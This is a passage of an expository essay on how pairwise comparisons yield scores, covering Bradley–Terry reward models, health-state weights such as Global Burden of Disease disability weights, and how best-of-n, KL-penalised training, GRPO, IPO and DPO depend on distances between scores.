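where β measures how much attention the rater gives to the relevant difference and η is a habitual leaning, for example towards the longer answer. Raters may split almost evenly because two answers are about equally good, which Xing calls "hard because close". They may also split evenly because one answer contains a dangerous error that few people notice, which is "hard because hidden". The Bradley–Terry model gives both pairs a small gap. Xing proves that the choice rates alone cannot separate these cases. For any assignment of values whatever, some combination of attention and habitual leanings would produce exactly the rates observed.

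### Training a reward model

So far we have assumed that each item has its own score, estimated from many comparisons. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two language models' answers, comes close to this. Sun and colleagues cite a count of 130 models and more than 1.7 million votes, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. Reward models are trained on far fewer comparisons per item. Each response typically appears in just one, so *N* responses yield *N*/2 comparisons.

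A reward model therefore doesn't estimate a separate score for each response. It is usually a language model with an extra layer, and it computes a score *r*(*x*, *y*) from the text of a prompt *x* and a response *y*. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of

−log σ(*r*(*x*, chosen response) − *r*(*x*, rejected response)),

where σ is the logistic curve. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) sets out. If the network gives both responses the same score, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 at a gap of 1 and to 0.007 at a gap of 5.

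If 100 people judged the same pair and 73 chose the first response, the loss would be lowest at a gap of about 1. With a single judgment, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the gap widens. The network's treatment of other pairs limits the gap. If the network cannot distinguish this pair from many similar ones, and the first kind of response won 73% of those comparisons, a gap near 1 fits them best. The distances therefore depend on which pairs the network treats as alike, as well as on how long training continues and any penalty for large scores. If raters always reject answers with a spelling mistake and always reject answers with lethal medical advice, nothing in this loss favors a larger gap for the medical advice.

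Raters sometimes say how much better one response is than another. Anthropic's early preference data, for example, used an eight-point scale. But according to Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, almost everyone reduces these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain regularity conditions, the differences between a reward model's scores approach the true differences as the number of comparisons grows. The proof doesn't solve the problems above, because it assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds. They describe the model as assuming that each response has a fixed true value and that raters' errors follow the same logistic distribution for every pair.

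### A separate zero for every prompt

In standard training data, both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Suppose we add an arbitrary number *f*(*x*) to the score of every response to prompt *x*, with a different number for each prompt. The loss depends only on

[*r*(*x*, chosen) + *f*(*x*)] − [*r*(*x*, rejected) + *f*(*x*)],

and *f*(*x*) cancels. The comparisons therefore leave each prompt with its own free zero point. A trained network will still output particular levels, but they come from its starting state and the way it generalises, and no judgment has tested them. A response with a score of 3 to one prompt may be worse than a response with a score of 1 to another. For the same reason, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes these scores as measures of relative preference, which make it hard to set a threshold for an acceptable answer.

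The offset for each prompt matters for a gamble only if the agent's choice affects which situation arises. It cancels when the agent is choosing between lotteries over responses to a single prompt, or when several prompts may come up but the choice doesn't affect their probabilities. If one action makes a medical emergency more likely and another makes a dispute about a bill more likely, comparing the two actions' expected scores requires a common zero for the two situations, which comparisons within prompts cannot determine.

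Comparing responses across prompts would connect the zeros. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to avoid such comparisons and argue that raters would make fewer mistakes, because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in value. But pairs that differ more in value, though easier to order, are worse for measuring distance. A judgment about a pair with a gap of 5 provides less than a thirtieth as much statistical information about the size of the gap as a judgment about an evenly matched pair.

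### Is the order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that developers can do without correct distances when they use a reward model to find the best response. A learned score *r̂* then only needs to agree with the true value *r* about every pair:

[*r̂*(1) − *r̂*(2)] × [*r*(1) − *r*(2)] > 0.

They call this order consistency. Any monotone transformation of the true values satisfies it, and the Bradley–Terry loss is one way to aim for it. Their alternative trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won or lost its comparison, without showing it the opponent, and uses the classifier's log odds as the score. That score reflects how often a response would beat a randomly drawn opponent, so the distances between scores depend on the pool of opponents. This is a problem when the options are gambles, though not when the task is to pick the best of several options whose outcomes are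 certain.

When people's choices are noisier for some pairs than for others, even the order of the scores can be wrong. In Xing's example, A is truly better than B and B is better than C. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, perhaps because C's faults are easy to see beside B and hard to see beside A. The majority is right about every pair, but when all pairs are compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks items by their total share of wins. B's win rates add up to 1.28 and A's to 1.20, so the model wrongly gives B the highest score.

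Xing gives a test that detects this kind of failure. If the log odds are differences between scores, they must add up to zero around any closed loop:

log odds(A over B) + log odds(B over C) + log odds(C over A) = 0.

In the example, the sum is 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, so no Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the three rates. Conversely, if the sum around every loop is zero, scores that reproduce the rates exist and are unique up to an added constant.

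Xing applied the test to Chatbot Arena votes, after removing ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. Loops that no set of scores could explain accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and would reach the observed figure less than 1% of the time. The scores are therefore a close but inexact summary of the votes. After allowing for sampling noise, the best scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per vote. Xing cautions that pooling votes from many people and prompts can itself create loops, and that the result doesn't show that inattention caused them.

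The test assumes the logistic curve, so it is often narrower than a test of whether any score fits. Suppose the true scores are 0, 0.62 and 3.09 and choices follow the normal curve. The choice rates are then about 73.1%, 99.3% and 99.9%, and the log odds around the loop add up to 1 + 5 − 6.9 = −0.9 rather than 0, even though a single set of scores explains all three rates. Debreu's quadruple condition avoids this assumption. In the Arena data, the choice between these two curves probably explains little, because the most one-sided pair had log odds of about 1.8, or a choice rate of 86%, and the curves nearly agree up to that rate.

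Passing the test would not establish that the distances measure value. If everyone is biased towards concise answers to the same degree in every comparison, the bias adds a fixed bonus to each concise answer's score, and every loop still adds up to zero. Typical reward-model data also cannot be tested this way, because each response appears in only one comparison and so the data contain no loops.

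### Two early welfare scores

Researchers have trained models on comparisons of wellbeing as well as comparisons of chatbot answers. ETHICS, a set of tests of moral judgment that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues first released in 2020, includes a task on utilitarianism. Crowdworkers wrote short first-person scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person involved. Other workers ranked the same scenarios, and the researchers discarded sets with substantial disagreement. They then trained a language model to give each scenario a number, and tested only whether the numbers put the scenarios in the right order.

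Hendrycks and colleagues explained that they did not ask for numerical ratings partly because utilities are defined only up to a positive affine transformation. That is true of vNM utilities, but a ranking of pleasantness is preserved by any increasing transformation. They also discarded the disputed sets, which was sensible for a test of order but removed much of the disagreement that a Bradley–Terry model uses to estimate distances. The remaining pairs record only which scenario is better, so a slightly nicer dinner can count the same as a narrow escape from death.

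In 2022 Mantas Mazeika, Hendrycks and others extended the approach to video. For their Video to Valence dataset, annotators judged which clips were more pleasant to watch, and the researchers trained models to predict these rankings. They presented relative judgments as a way to predict wellbeing along a continuous spectrum, but a continuous spectrum isn't necessarily cardinal.

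## How well did comparisons work for weighting states of health?

To compare treatments that save lives with treatments that relieve pain, health economists need to know how much a year in pain is worth relative to a year in full health. They have tried to measure this using gambles, trade-offs, ratings, rankings and simple comparisons, so their results show how well comparisons work relative to the other methods.

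### Gambles, years and ratings

Suppose an interviewer wants to know how one person values living with chronic back pain, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0.

In a standard gamble, the person chooses between living with back pain for certain and a treatment that brings either full health or immediate death. The interviewer varies the chance of full health until the person is indifferent. The value of the back pain is this break-even probability. In a time trade-off, the person compares ten years with the pain to a shorter life in full health. If eight healthy years are as good to the person as ten painful ones, the value is 8/10.

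A visual analogue scale is a line on which a respondent marks how good a health state is. *Health-related quality of life after traumatic brain injury* uses a version that runs from 0 for the worst imaginable health to 100 for the best. If a respondent rates back pain at 65 and death at 5, rescaling so that death is 0 and the best health is 1 gives back pain a value of (65 − 5) / (100 − 5), or 0.63.

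| Method | The person's answer | Value of back pain | Highest risk of death worth taking for a cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | Indifferent at an 85% chance of full health | 0.85 | 15% |
| Time trade-off | 8 healthy years are as good as 10 in pain | 0.80 | 20% |
| Visual analogue scale | Back pain at 65, death at 5 | 0.63 | 37% |

These answers are invented, but their order is typical. For states better than death, standard gambles tend to give the highest values and visual analogue scales the lowest, though the differences vary in size between studies.

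The methods differ partly because each result reflects something besides the value of the health state. People who dislike risk demand a high chance of full health, which raises the standard-gamble value. Probability weighting can raise it too. With the average weighting parameters given earlier, a stated 0.85 corresponds to a utility of about 0.76. The time trade-off assumes that every year of life counts equally. The years a person gives up come at the end, so someone who cares less about distant years gives up more of them, which lowers the value. If the back pain is really worth 0.85 and each year counts 5% less than the one before, the person will accept about 8.1 healthy years, for a value of 0.81. Marking a line requires no sacrifice, so it has the same problems as other ratings.

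States worse than death create a further difficulty. *Use of Bayesian methods to model the SF-6D* describes interviews in which people valued five states using gambles between full health and "the pits", the worst state in the questionnaire. They then valued the pits against death. Anyone who thought the pits worse than death chose between certain death and a gamble between full health and the pits. Suppose such a person is indifferent when the chance of full health is 0.8. With death at 0 and full health at 1, expected utility requires 0 = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × *u*, so the pits have a utility of −4. The researchers instead recorded the negative of the probability, −0.8, which keeps every value above −1.

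This convention also changes the values of the other states. If another state is as good as a 60% chance of full health and a 40% chance of the pits, its value is 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.28 under the convention, but 0.6 − 0.4 × 4 = −1 under expected utility. The recorded value ranks the state above death, although the person's answers imply that it is much worse than death.

### Values from rankings

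Interviewers often ask people to rank health states as a warm-up for harder questions. In 2003 the health researcher Joshua Salomon proposed using those rankings to estimate cardinal values. He used a UK survey in which 3,395 people each ranked 13 hypothetical states, along with unconsciousness and immediate death. The hypothetical states came from a set of 42 that differed in mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. The same people later valued their 13 states by time trade-off.

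Salomon treated each ranking as a series of choices, in which the person chooses the top state, then the top state of those that remain, and so on. He fitted a logistic model to these choices, with a separate penalty for each level of each problem. The distances again come from inconsistent answers, which were common. *Results from an exploratory study to test the performance of EQ-5D-3L* reports that only 19% of people in the UK survey kept their states in the same order when they moved from ranking to a visual analogue scale.

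The rank-based values had a correlation of about 0.985 with the average time trade-off values. But an ordinary correlation ignores the zero and unit of a scale, and the model left both arbitrary. Salomon set full health to 1 and tried three ways of fixing another point. He then measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which falls if two sets of values differ in level or spread:

| Other fixed point | Agreement with time trade-off values |
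|---|---|
| Worst state takes its observed time trade-off value | 0.97 |
| Worst state takes the value 0 | 0.57 |
| Death takes the value 0, using its place in the rankings | 0.60 |

A model fitted directly to the time trade-off answers reached 0.99. With the best anchor, the rank-based values were off by 0.067 on average, compared with 0.040 for the direct model. For states better than death, if we take the time trade-off values as the standard, these are also the typical errors in the break-even probability for a gamble between full health and death. The rankings therefore recovered the distances between states well, but placing the states correctly on the scale required a time trade-off answer.

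Death was the outlier, with 82% of people placing it higher in the time trade-off than in their ranking. On average, people ranked 1.8 states below death but gave 4.8 states a lower time trade-off value than death. Flynn, Louviere and colleagues (2008), in *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments*, warn that the assumptions behind such models fail for some people's choices between living states and death. Someone who prefers any life to death always chooses the living state, so the model cannot assign a finite distance between death and the other states. In pooled data, the position of death then depends partly on how many such people are in the sample.

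Other evidence supports Salomon's result. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* reports that values derived from rankings agreed closely with time trade-off and standard-gamble values, and varied less between cultures than standard-gamble weights did. It also reports serious statistical objections to the modelling assumptions, which are reasons to limit the number of states people rank and to pay attention to how they arrive at their rankings.

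Averaging people's ranks is not enough to weight states of health. In *Acute and chronic impact of cardiovascular events on health state utilities*, people ranked three acute conditions and then valued them by time trade-off. Stroke was the worst and acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, was the least bad. Heart failure was 54% of the way up from stroke to acute coronary syndrome by average rank, but 79% of the way up by time trade-off. With only three states, average ranks can't show that two are close together and both far from the third unless people often differ on which of the close two is worse.

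### From "who is healthier?" to a disability weight

The largest use of comparisons to weight states of health is the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury. It gives every condition a disability weight from 0 (full health) to 1 (a loss equivalent to death), so a weight of 0.2 corresponds to a health value of 0.8. A small group of health professionals set the weights for the 1996 version. For the 2010 version, Salomon, Vos and colleagues asked the general public instead, as reported in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (2012).

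The order of the conditions came from simple comparisons. Respondents compared two hypothetical people, described in everyday language, and said which was healthier. Interviewers asked 13,902 adults in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the US 15 of these questions each, using 108 conditions that could be described in 35 words or fewer. Another 16,328 people from 167 countries took part online, where the different versions of the survey together covered all 220 conditions. The two groups made 379,492 judgments in total.

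The first estimate of the distances came from a probit regression, the normal-curve model of the last section. The resulting scores were similar across surveys, with each survey's scores having a correlation of at least 0.9 with the pooled scores, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. But the scores could not show how many years of deafness are as bad as losing one year of life, because nobody had compared any condition with death.

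That information came from a different kind of question, which one version of the online survey included for 30 conditions. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues, 2015), which repeated the method in Europe, describes how it works. One health programme prevents 1,000 people from getting an illness that kills them quickly. Another prevents between 1,500 and 10,000 people from getting an illness that isn't fatal but causes lifelong problems. Respondents say which programme benefits the population's health more. If preventing 1,000 deaths is as good as preventing 5,000 cases of blindness, the disability weight of blindness is 1,000/5,000, or 0.2.

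Two anchors would have been enough to convert the probit scores into weights if the scores had already measured health loss on a cardinal scale. Instead the researchers fitted a straight line between the scores and the log odds of the weights implied by the programme questions. If *s* is a condition's score, with higher scores for worse health, its weight *w* follows

ln[*w* / (1 − *w*)] = *a* + *b·s*.

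They chose this form because earlier evidence suggested that the log odds of disability weights follow a normal distribution. (They also averaged over the variation between surveys, which the example below leaves out.)

This transformation is monotone but not affine, so it changes the relative distances between conditions. For example, three conditions with evenly spaced scores that correspond to log odds of −4, −2 and 0 have disability weights of 0.018, 0.119 and 0.5. The middle condition's break-even probability between the mildest and the most severe is 0.5 on the original scores, but (0.5 − 0.119) / (0.5 − 0.018), or 0.79, on the weights. An agent using the original scores would therefore exchange the middle condition for a 60% chance of the mildest and a 40% chance of the most severe, but an agent using the weights would refuse.

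Comparisons therefore produced usable health weights only after a different kind of question had anchored the weights to death and helped to adjust the distances between them. The support for that adjustment is weakest for mild conditions. Even the largest programme, with 10,000 beneficiaries, tests only whether a weight is above or below 0.1. Of the 220 final weights, 58 are below 0.05, which means that a year lost to early death counts as much as more than 20 years lived with the condition. The difference between a weight of 0.05 and one of 0.01 depends largely on the statistical assumptions.

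None of these questions involved a risk to one person either, so using the weights to choose between gambles requires a further assumption about risk.

### Health, welfare and wording

Some of the new weights were very different from the old ones. *The Lancet Global Health Commission on Global Eye Health* describes the debate that followed when the weight of blindness fell from 0.600 to 0.195, greatly reducing the apparent global importance of cataracts. The change would also affect which risks are worth taking. A patient maximising expected health would accept up to a 60% risk of death to restore their sight under the old weight, but only up to 19.5% under the new one.

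Part of the explanation may be that the new question was about health rather than welfare. *The impact of social and psychological consequences of disease* recounts the earlier criticism that health cannot, or should not, be separated from general welfare, because the same symptom can be a minor problem in one society and cause severe stigma in another. Salomon and colleagues responded by measuring the loss of health alone, which they expected to vary less between societies. That makes the weights easier to apply worldwide but less suitable as measures of welfare. Haagsma and colleagues also note that people may not regard some disabilities as "being ill". In their results, profound intellectual disability has a weight of 0.213, compared with 0.365 for chronic back pain without leg pain.

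The wording of the descriptions was a separate problem. Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015), in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, added the European answers and reworded 30 of the descriptions. The weight of complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 to 0.215 once its description mentioned difficulty in communicating and relating to other people. The weight of treated spinal cord injuries below the neck rose from 0.047 to 0.296 after incontinence was added to the description. These changes are much larger than most of those that came from adding 30,660 new respondents. Salomon and colleagues accepted that the choice of words can matter more than differences between countries.

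### Disagreement and weak anchors

Critics also thought the 2012 paper overstated international agreement. Two sets of weights can be highly correlated even when individual weights differ greatly. For example, Haagsma and colleagues found a weight of 0.205 for a recently broken pelvis in their European survey, compared with 0.390 in the 2010 set. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* cites a household survey in Cape Town whose weights also differed significantly from the 2010 set. The 2012 paper concedes that its household surveys could not show whether countries agree on trade-offs between fatal and non-fatal conditions, because only online respondents answered the programme questions.

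Another objection was that nobody had validated the step from ordinal answers to weights with meaningful ratios. The 2015 revision gives the usual reasoning that people disagree more often when two losses of health are similar. It also reports that when 7,810 people saw the same pair twice in one survey, only 71% gave the same answer both times. This inconsistency supplies the variation the regression needs, but it doesn't show that equal rates of agreement mean equal differences in health.

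The anchoring questions have worked less well than the comparisons. When Haagsma and colleagues put them to the general public in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, the answers depended little on the size of the programme. Raising the number of beneficiaries from 1,500 to 10,000 increased the share choosing that programme by only 12 percentage points among the least educated respondents and 19 points among the most educated. The answers also varied little between mild and severe conditions. Both patterns would appear if many people were answering at random. The researchers discarded these answers and used the 2010 weights to place their own comparisons on the scale.

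The 2015 revision also kept the anchoring answers from the 2010 online survey, although its authors now considered that type of question unsuitable for that purpose. Haagsma and colleagues suggest trying the time trade-off or the standard gamble instead, but warn that both are hard to use in an online survey of the general public.

In 2020, *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* described the Global Burden of Disease weights as the most frequently used set. Researchers have since estimated national sets, such as the one in *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* (Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021), which covers 231 health states and uses answers from 37,318 people in Japan. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* used new comparisons but took its anchors from the 2013 weights, citing the poor quality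 of the public's answers to programme questions in online surveys. The position of death on the Dutch scale therefore depends on volunteers who answered the 2010 online survey, in which 93% of participants had higher education.

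## Which uses of a reward model depend on distances between scores?

Health economists need correct distances between scores because they add up years of life that carry different weights. AI developers use reward models to select responses, train policies and guide agents, and these tasks differ in how much they depend on the distances between scores.

### Picking the best of several responses

In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Any order-preserving transformation of the scores leaves that choice unchanged. Suppose a model is equally likely to give any of three responses, with scores of 0, 1 and 2. With four samples, the best response appears at least once with probability 1 − (2/3)⁴, so the system returns it 80% of the time, the middle one 19% of the time and the worst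 one 1% of the time. These percentages would be the same if the scores were 0, 1 and 4. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) trains a model to imitate this procedure, and its objective is also unaffected by such transformations because it uses only each response's rank among those the starting model would give.

An earlier analysis found best-of-*n* suboptimal when judged by expected true reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, instead judge it by its win rate, the chance that its response beats one from the starting model. By this standard, best-of-*n* with a well-chosen *n* is optimal if the reward model puts most pairs of typical responses in the right order. They prefer the win rate partly because it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists when the only evidence is comparisons.

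However, a selection method can have a high win rate and still a large expected loss. Sriraman and Block prove that a small error in ordering pairs does not guarantee a small loss in expected true reward. For example, suppose 1% of responses are disasters worth −1,000, the rest are worth between 0 and 1, and the reward model wrongly ranks the disasters first but orders everything else correctly. It gets only about 2% of pairs wrong. The response it picks from four samples still has a win rate of about 77%, compared with 80% for a perfect reward model. But that response is a disaster about 4% of the time, which lowers the expected true reward by about 39 points. Best-of-*n* needs only the order of the scores, but we need the distances between true values to know how much a mistake in that order matters.

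### Training with a penalty for leaving the starting policy

Developers also use reward models to change the policy itself. The usual objective is the policy's expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀:

Σ π(*y*)·*r*(*y*) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)] over the new policy's responses. It is zero if the two policies are the same, and β sets its strength. Now define a policy π\* by

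π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β·log *Z* − β·KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is highest when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

With β at 1 and three equally likely responses, the formula gives the following shares:

| | Worst | Middle | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
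| Best of four, either set of scores | 1% | 19% | 80% |
| Penalised training, scores 0, 1, 2 | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| Penalised training, scores 0, 1, 4 | 2% | 5% | 94% |

Raising the top score from 2 to 4 changes the odds of the best response against the middle one from about 2.7 to 1 to about 20 to 1. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The optimum therefore depends on ratios of differences, which is the information in a cardinal scale. Adjusting β cannot correct wrong spacing between scores. For example, with β at 2, the scores 0, 1 and 4 give shares of 10%, 16% and 74%, so the best response is still too common relative to the middle one.

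The formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model. If 73% of raters prefer one response to another, the gap between the two responses' scores is 1. If the responses start out equally likely, training with β at 1 makes the preferred one 2.7 times as likely as the other, which matches the raters' odds. With β at 0.1, the odds become about 22,000 to 1. The distance between scores determines how far training turns a disagreement among raters into near certainty.

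### Trade-offs between prompts

The formula treats every prompt separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for all of them, so a change that improves its answers to one prompt can worsen its answers to another. Training maximises the average over prompts. Suppose a change raises the expected score by 0.8 on questions about spelling and lowers it by 0.5 on equally common questions about medicine. Ignoring the penalty, the change improves the average. But if raters overlook many medical errors, the medical scores may be too close together. If correcting this doubled the gaps between them, the drop would be 1.0, and training should not make the change. Adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores would still make no difference, but scores for different prompts must share a unit.

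Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method that DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024, removes that common unit. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and gives each an "advantage":

advantage = (score − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 become advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do scores of 0, 10 and 20. Scores of 0, 1 and 4 become −0.98, −0.39 and 1.37. The conversion therefore preserves relative distances within a group but gives every group the same overall spread.

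When GRPO compares only two responses, it discards even the relative distances between scores. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that the advantages are always +1 and −1, whether the scores differ by 0.01 or by 10. In very large groups, GRPO maximises the expected score divided by the standard deviation of the scores. They also show that GRPO's penalty acts differently from the usual KL penalty, so its final policies don't follow the exponential formula. Dropping the division by the standard deviation and using the usual KL penalty would restore that formula.

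When a checker marks each answer right or wrong, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of scores gives extra weight to very hard and very easy problems. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO maximises a monotone rescaling of *p*, the chance of a correct answer. For large groups, this rescaling is 2·arcsin(√*p*). Raising *p* from 50% to 60% on one problem adds 0.20 to the objective, while raising it from 5% to 11% on another adds 0.23. GRPO would therefore favour the second change, although the first produces more correct answers. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) estimates that, across 215,608 mathematics problems, those with very high or very low success rates supplied 24.7% of the training signal with the division and 13.9% without it.

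A developer may want extra weight on hard problems, but this weighting is less suitable when the size of a reward has its own meaning. *When Should a VLM Look?* (2026) studies models that receive a fixed penalty for some of their extra looks at an image. Under GRPO, the same penalty has a large effect when a group's answers are all right or all wrong, and a small effect when they are mixed. The proposed solution is to divide only the answer reward by its spread and leave the penalty in its original units. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, drops the division altogether.

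### Reshaping the scores

Comparisons only partly determine the spacing between scores, so some developers choose it deliberately. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, argue that Bradley–Terry scores reward improvements to already good responses too much. Suppose one response beats a good reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. With β at 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the odds of producing the second response rather than the first by about 10, although most people would see little difference between them.

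Their alternative is the log-sigmoid transformation,

*u* = log σ(*r* − *r*ref),

where σ is the logistic curve and *r*ref is the reference answer's score. This equals the logarithm of the chance that the response beats the reference, so the factor of 10 falls to 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Subtracting the reference score also removes the arbitrary zero point of each prompt, which would otherwise affect the result of any non-linear transformation. In experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, the transformed scores gave better results for a given distance from the starting policy.

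The transformation also makes it harder for a high score on one quality to compensate for a low score on another. Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness with one that beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The two responses have about the same total raw score, but after the transformation, training favours the balanced one by a factor of 1.8.

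Good results in training don't make the new distances a measure of welfare. On raw scores of −2, 0 and 2 relative to the reference, the middle outcome has a break-even probability of 0.5. The transformation raises it to 0.72. If we lower the reference so that the same outcomes score 2, 4 and 6, the transformed scores give 0.87, and if we raise it so that they score −6, −4 and −2, they give 0.51. Wang and colleagues set the reference for helpfulness at the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses. That may be a sensible standard for a good answer, but it contains no information about which gambles are worth taking.

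*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) discards the original distances by replacing each score with its quantile, the chance that the response beats a random response from the starting policy, counting a tie as half a win. The scores 0, 1, 2 and the scores 0, 1, 4 both become 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, so penalised training with β at 1 gives shares of 23%, 32% and 45% in either case. Any strictly increasing transformation of the original scores would lead to the same policy.

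Distances between quantiles reflect how common responses are rather than how good they are. A response worse than 99.9% of what the starting model writes has a quantile close to 0, whether it is slightly clumsy or lethal. Balashankar and colleagues transform the quantiles to suit how the model will be used after training. For example, a model that will use best-of-*n* needs a different spacing from one that will give its first response. In their experiments, choosing the spacing this way raised win rates by up to 3–8%.

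Identity preference optimisation (IPO) keeps more of the information in the choice rates. It maximises the average chance that people prefer the policy's response to one from a fixed comparison policy, minus the usual penalty. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) places it in a family of objectives that apply an increasing function Ψ to the chance *q* that people prefer one response to another. IPO uses *q* itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, corresponds to log[*q*/(1 − *q*)] if the Bradley–Terry model holds. Raising *q* from 99% to 99.9% then increases Ψ by 0.009 for IPO but by 2.3 for DPO.

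The difference is largest when raters are unanimous. The log odds are then infinite, and nothing in the comparison stops DPO from widening the gap between the two responses. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives IPO's loss for a comparison as

(change in the log odds of the chosen response against the rejected one − 1/(2τ))²,

where τ is the strength of the penalty. Training therefore aims for a finite gap. For two responses considered on their own, if a proportion *p* of raters choose the first, the best change in log odds is (2*p* − 1)/(2τ). This is the straight-line link function from the discussion of comparisons, with a different unit. It prevents a unanimous preference from overwhelming the penalty, as *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) explains, but it also assigns the same gap to every unanimous preference,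 however much is at stake.

### Errors at the top of the scale

Training selects for high scores, so it also selects for responses that the reward model overrates. The penalty is meant to limit this by keeping the policy close to responses on which the reward model is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the penalty can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential.

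Suppose a policy moves a share 10/*t* of its probability to responses that the reward model overrates by more than *t*. This raises its expected score by roughly 10 or more without making its responses any better. The penalty depends on how rare those responses were at the start:

| Overrated by more than *t* | Share moved there | KL divergence if they started with probability 1/*t*² (heavy tail) | KL divergence if they started with probability *e*^(−*t*) (light tail) |
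|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can keep the gain and make the divergence arbitrarily small by moving a smaller share of its probability to more extreme errors, whereas with the light tail the divergence stays near 10. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes the optimal policy's true value grow without bound.

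The order of the scores doesn't determine whether their tails are light or heavy. Exponentiating normally distributed scores, which have light tails, keeps their order but makes the tail heavy. Best-of-*n* would still select the same responses, but penalised training could go from safe to exploitable. Bounding the scores rules out this particular failure. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their score distributions were mostly consistent with light tails. They warn that errors are probably not independent of true value, and that future reward models could have heavier tails.

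Best-of-*n* can exploit errors in the order of the scores, which bounding the scores does not correct. If the reward model wrongly ranks 1% of responses above all the others, best-of-*n* selects one of them 4% of the time with four samples and 63% of the time with 100. Sriraman and Block confirm that best-of-*n* remains vulnerable when *n* is large, even when performance is measured by win rate. They propose a version that penalises responses the starting model is unlikely to give, and prove that its performance doesn't decline as *n* grows.

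Squeezing the scores together to avoid extreme values can slow training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that the time needed to improve a policy by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance of the scores raised to the power −1/3, where the variance is taken over the responses that the starting policy is likely to give. Cutting this variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. A reward model that orders every pair correctly can still train a policy extremely slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to all the likely responses. A less accurate model that separates them more can produce faster progress. Multiplying all the scores by a constant above 1 would also raise the variance, so Razin and colleagues normalise the scores in their experiments to compare how far apart models place the responses,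 regardless of the unit each model uses.

This result gives developers a reason to care about distances that is unrelated to welfare. The spacing that trains a policy fastest depends on which responses the policy currently gives, so a reward model that works well for one language model can work badly for another. How much better one outcome is for a person than another stays the same whichever language model is being trained.

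### Known texts and uncertain outcomes

So far the reward model has scored finished texts, and nothing about a text is uncertain when the system selects it. When an agent makes a payment or changes a patient's dose, the outcome depends partly on chance, so the break-even probability directly affects its choice. Suppose the agent can either take the middle of three outcomes for certain or accept a gamble between the best and the worst. Changing the outcome scores from 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 1 and 4 lowers the break-even probability of the best outcome from 0.5 to 0.25, so the agent would switch from refusing a gamble with a 40% chance of the best outcome to accepting it.

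Whether the distances matter depends on what the reward model scores. If raters compare the actions themselves and take the risks into account, the agent needs only the order of the actions. If the reward model scores outcomes and the agent averages over them, the distances affect the order of the actions. This is true even with best-of-*n*, where an agent might write ten plans, calculate the expected score of each and choose the highest. An order-preserving transformation of the ten expected scores would not change its choice, but applying the same transformation to the outcomes' scores before averaging could. Sun and colleagues' argument for order consistency therefore does not extend to averaging over outcomes.

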